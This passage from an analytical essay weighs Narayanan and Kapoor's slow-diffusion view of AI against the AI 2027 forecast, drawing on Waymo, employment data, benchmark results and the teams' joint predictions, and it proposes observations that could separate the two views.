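Waymo's cars, Newman's main example of AI that needs long real-world experience, had a great deal of it by late 2026. According to Waymo's own analyses, they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But after about two decades of development, they still carry passengers only in some cities.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, because even cars that are much safer than people on average can fail in rare situations that their makers did not anticipate, and Waymo has to earn trust one place at a time. It also fits Narayanan's rule that an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling situations where mistakes are serious. Waymo's cars have the last two, but they can only drive. Waymo's record can't show whether a more general system would need as much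 practice, which is the question Alexander raised with his example of teenage drivers.

The evidence on employment is harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and mentions AI as a possible cause. AI can hardly have started the decline, because GPT-4 was then a month old and few firms had built anything with it. It could be responsible for more of the later decline.

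Call centres are a better test because answering customers was one of the first jobs companies tried to give chatbots. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the Philippines, the industry still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its association. Employment has changed, but slowly given that chatbots had been able to hold a conversation for three years.

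Narayanan offers an explanation from software engineering, where workers adopted AI unusually early. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. AI speeds up only the middle part, which was perhaps a third of the work. Even if AI did that part instantly, an engineer would finish the whole job only 1.5 times as fast, and cheaper software might increase demand by more than that. He also cites translation, where AI was close to human quality nearly a decade ago and the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

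### The joint statement a year later

Asterisk published the two teams' shared expectations in November 2025, and several have dates that make them possible to check.

They thought a single AI system might match or exceed human experts on all the standard benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028, possibly even on the ARC-AGI tests, which use unfamiliar puzzles to measure reasoning. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The prediction covers many other tests and has up to two years left to run, but it looks likely to come true.

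The five authors also wrote that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". If mathematics counts as science, this expectation has already failed in part, because the Navier–Stokes result met that description more than two years early. People chose the problem, but few would say that a scientist lacks independence for working on a famous open question. The expectation may still hold in fields that depend on laboratory work, because an AI system there would have to wait for physical experiments.

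They had also expected AI below strong AGI to be unable to work autonomously for long periods. According to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The statement doesn't define "long", but few people in 2025 would have called a much shorter period long.

Other predictions have held so far. Humans still do most jobs, and an observer from 2025 would recognise the world of December 2026. Nobody can yet assess the remark that AI might be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

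Both teams signed the statement, so its errors do not favour either in any simple way. Both underestimated what AI could do by itself in the laboratory. The *AI 2027* team had been moving its dates later, but events have since brought it back towards its original scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, can accept that they were wrong about mathematics without changing their economic forecast.

### Why neither trend refutes the other side

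Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the delay to the reorganisation of work after AI becomes capable, which Narayanan says has barely begun even in software. A proof of a famous conjecture does not shorten that delay. Weak AI also doesn't explain why translators' employment held up, because the AI was good.

Narayanan and Kapoor can disregard a benchmark score, but some capability gains would count against their view. If a new model learned a job as quickly as a good recruit and made no more mistakes, part of the delay in adoption would disappear as soon as the model was released.

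Slow diffusion is likewise only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the important adopters before 2028 in that scenario are AI companies. Kokotajlo agreed with Narayanan in 2025 that the world of 2027 would look much like the present, so both would have given a high probability to ordinary employment figures in 2026, and such figures hardly change the odds between their views. Evidence that AI companies were slow to use their own systems would count much more against the scenario, but METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite.

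That defence would fail if AI companies automated nearly all of their research and several years then passed without large effects elsewhere. Slow diffusion would then be strong evidence against *AI 2027*. As of December 2026, research at Anthropic appears to be heavily assisted by AI but not fully automated, which is close to the level of automation at which the two sides begin to expect different things.

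### Observations that would separate them

The table lists four developments that could change the odds within the next few years. They follow from each side's arguments, but neither team has endorsed them as tests.

| What to observe | If Narayanan and Kapoor are right | If the *AI 2027* authors are right |
|---|---|---|
| How well a new model does a job that AI has had little chance to practise in real workplaces | Poorly at first, with most of the improvement coming after people start using it | Well from the start, and better with each release |
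| The pace of progress at a company that has automated most of its research | Faster for a while, then steady or slower | Keeps accelerating |
| Reliability from one model to the next | Rises gradually, through experience in use | Rises quickly, through research inside the company |
| Skill at work that no computer can grade | Stays far behind skill at checkable work | Catches up soon after |

The most informative of these would be AI quickly becoming more useful in the real world without long deployment, because that would undermine the claim that AI has to learn from real-world use, which takes time. Testers could pick one occupation, give a new model realistic assignments on the day of its release, and have experienced workers judge the results without knowing who produced them. They could repeat the test a year later with the same model and whatever its users had learned by then. If the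 model did almost as well on the first day, the year of use would have added little. The comparison with electricity would look much stronger if the model had been nearly useless until firms adapted to it.

Narayanan's team has begun related work, which it calls open-world evaluation. In its first such test, agents had to build an app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant dealing with real software and procedures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

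Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capabilities jumped once in early 2026, without a change in the rate of progress. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on models that the company had not released, so outsiders may not see the evidence that separates the two views until some time after it exists.
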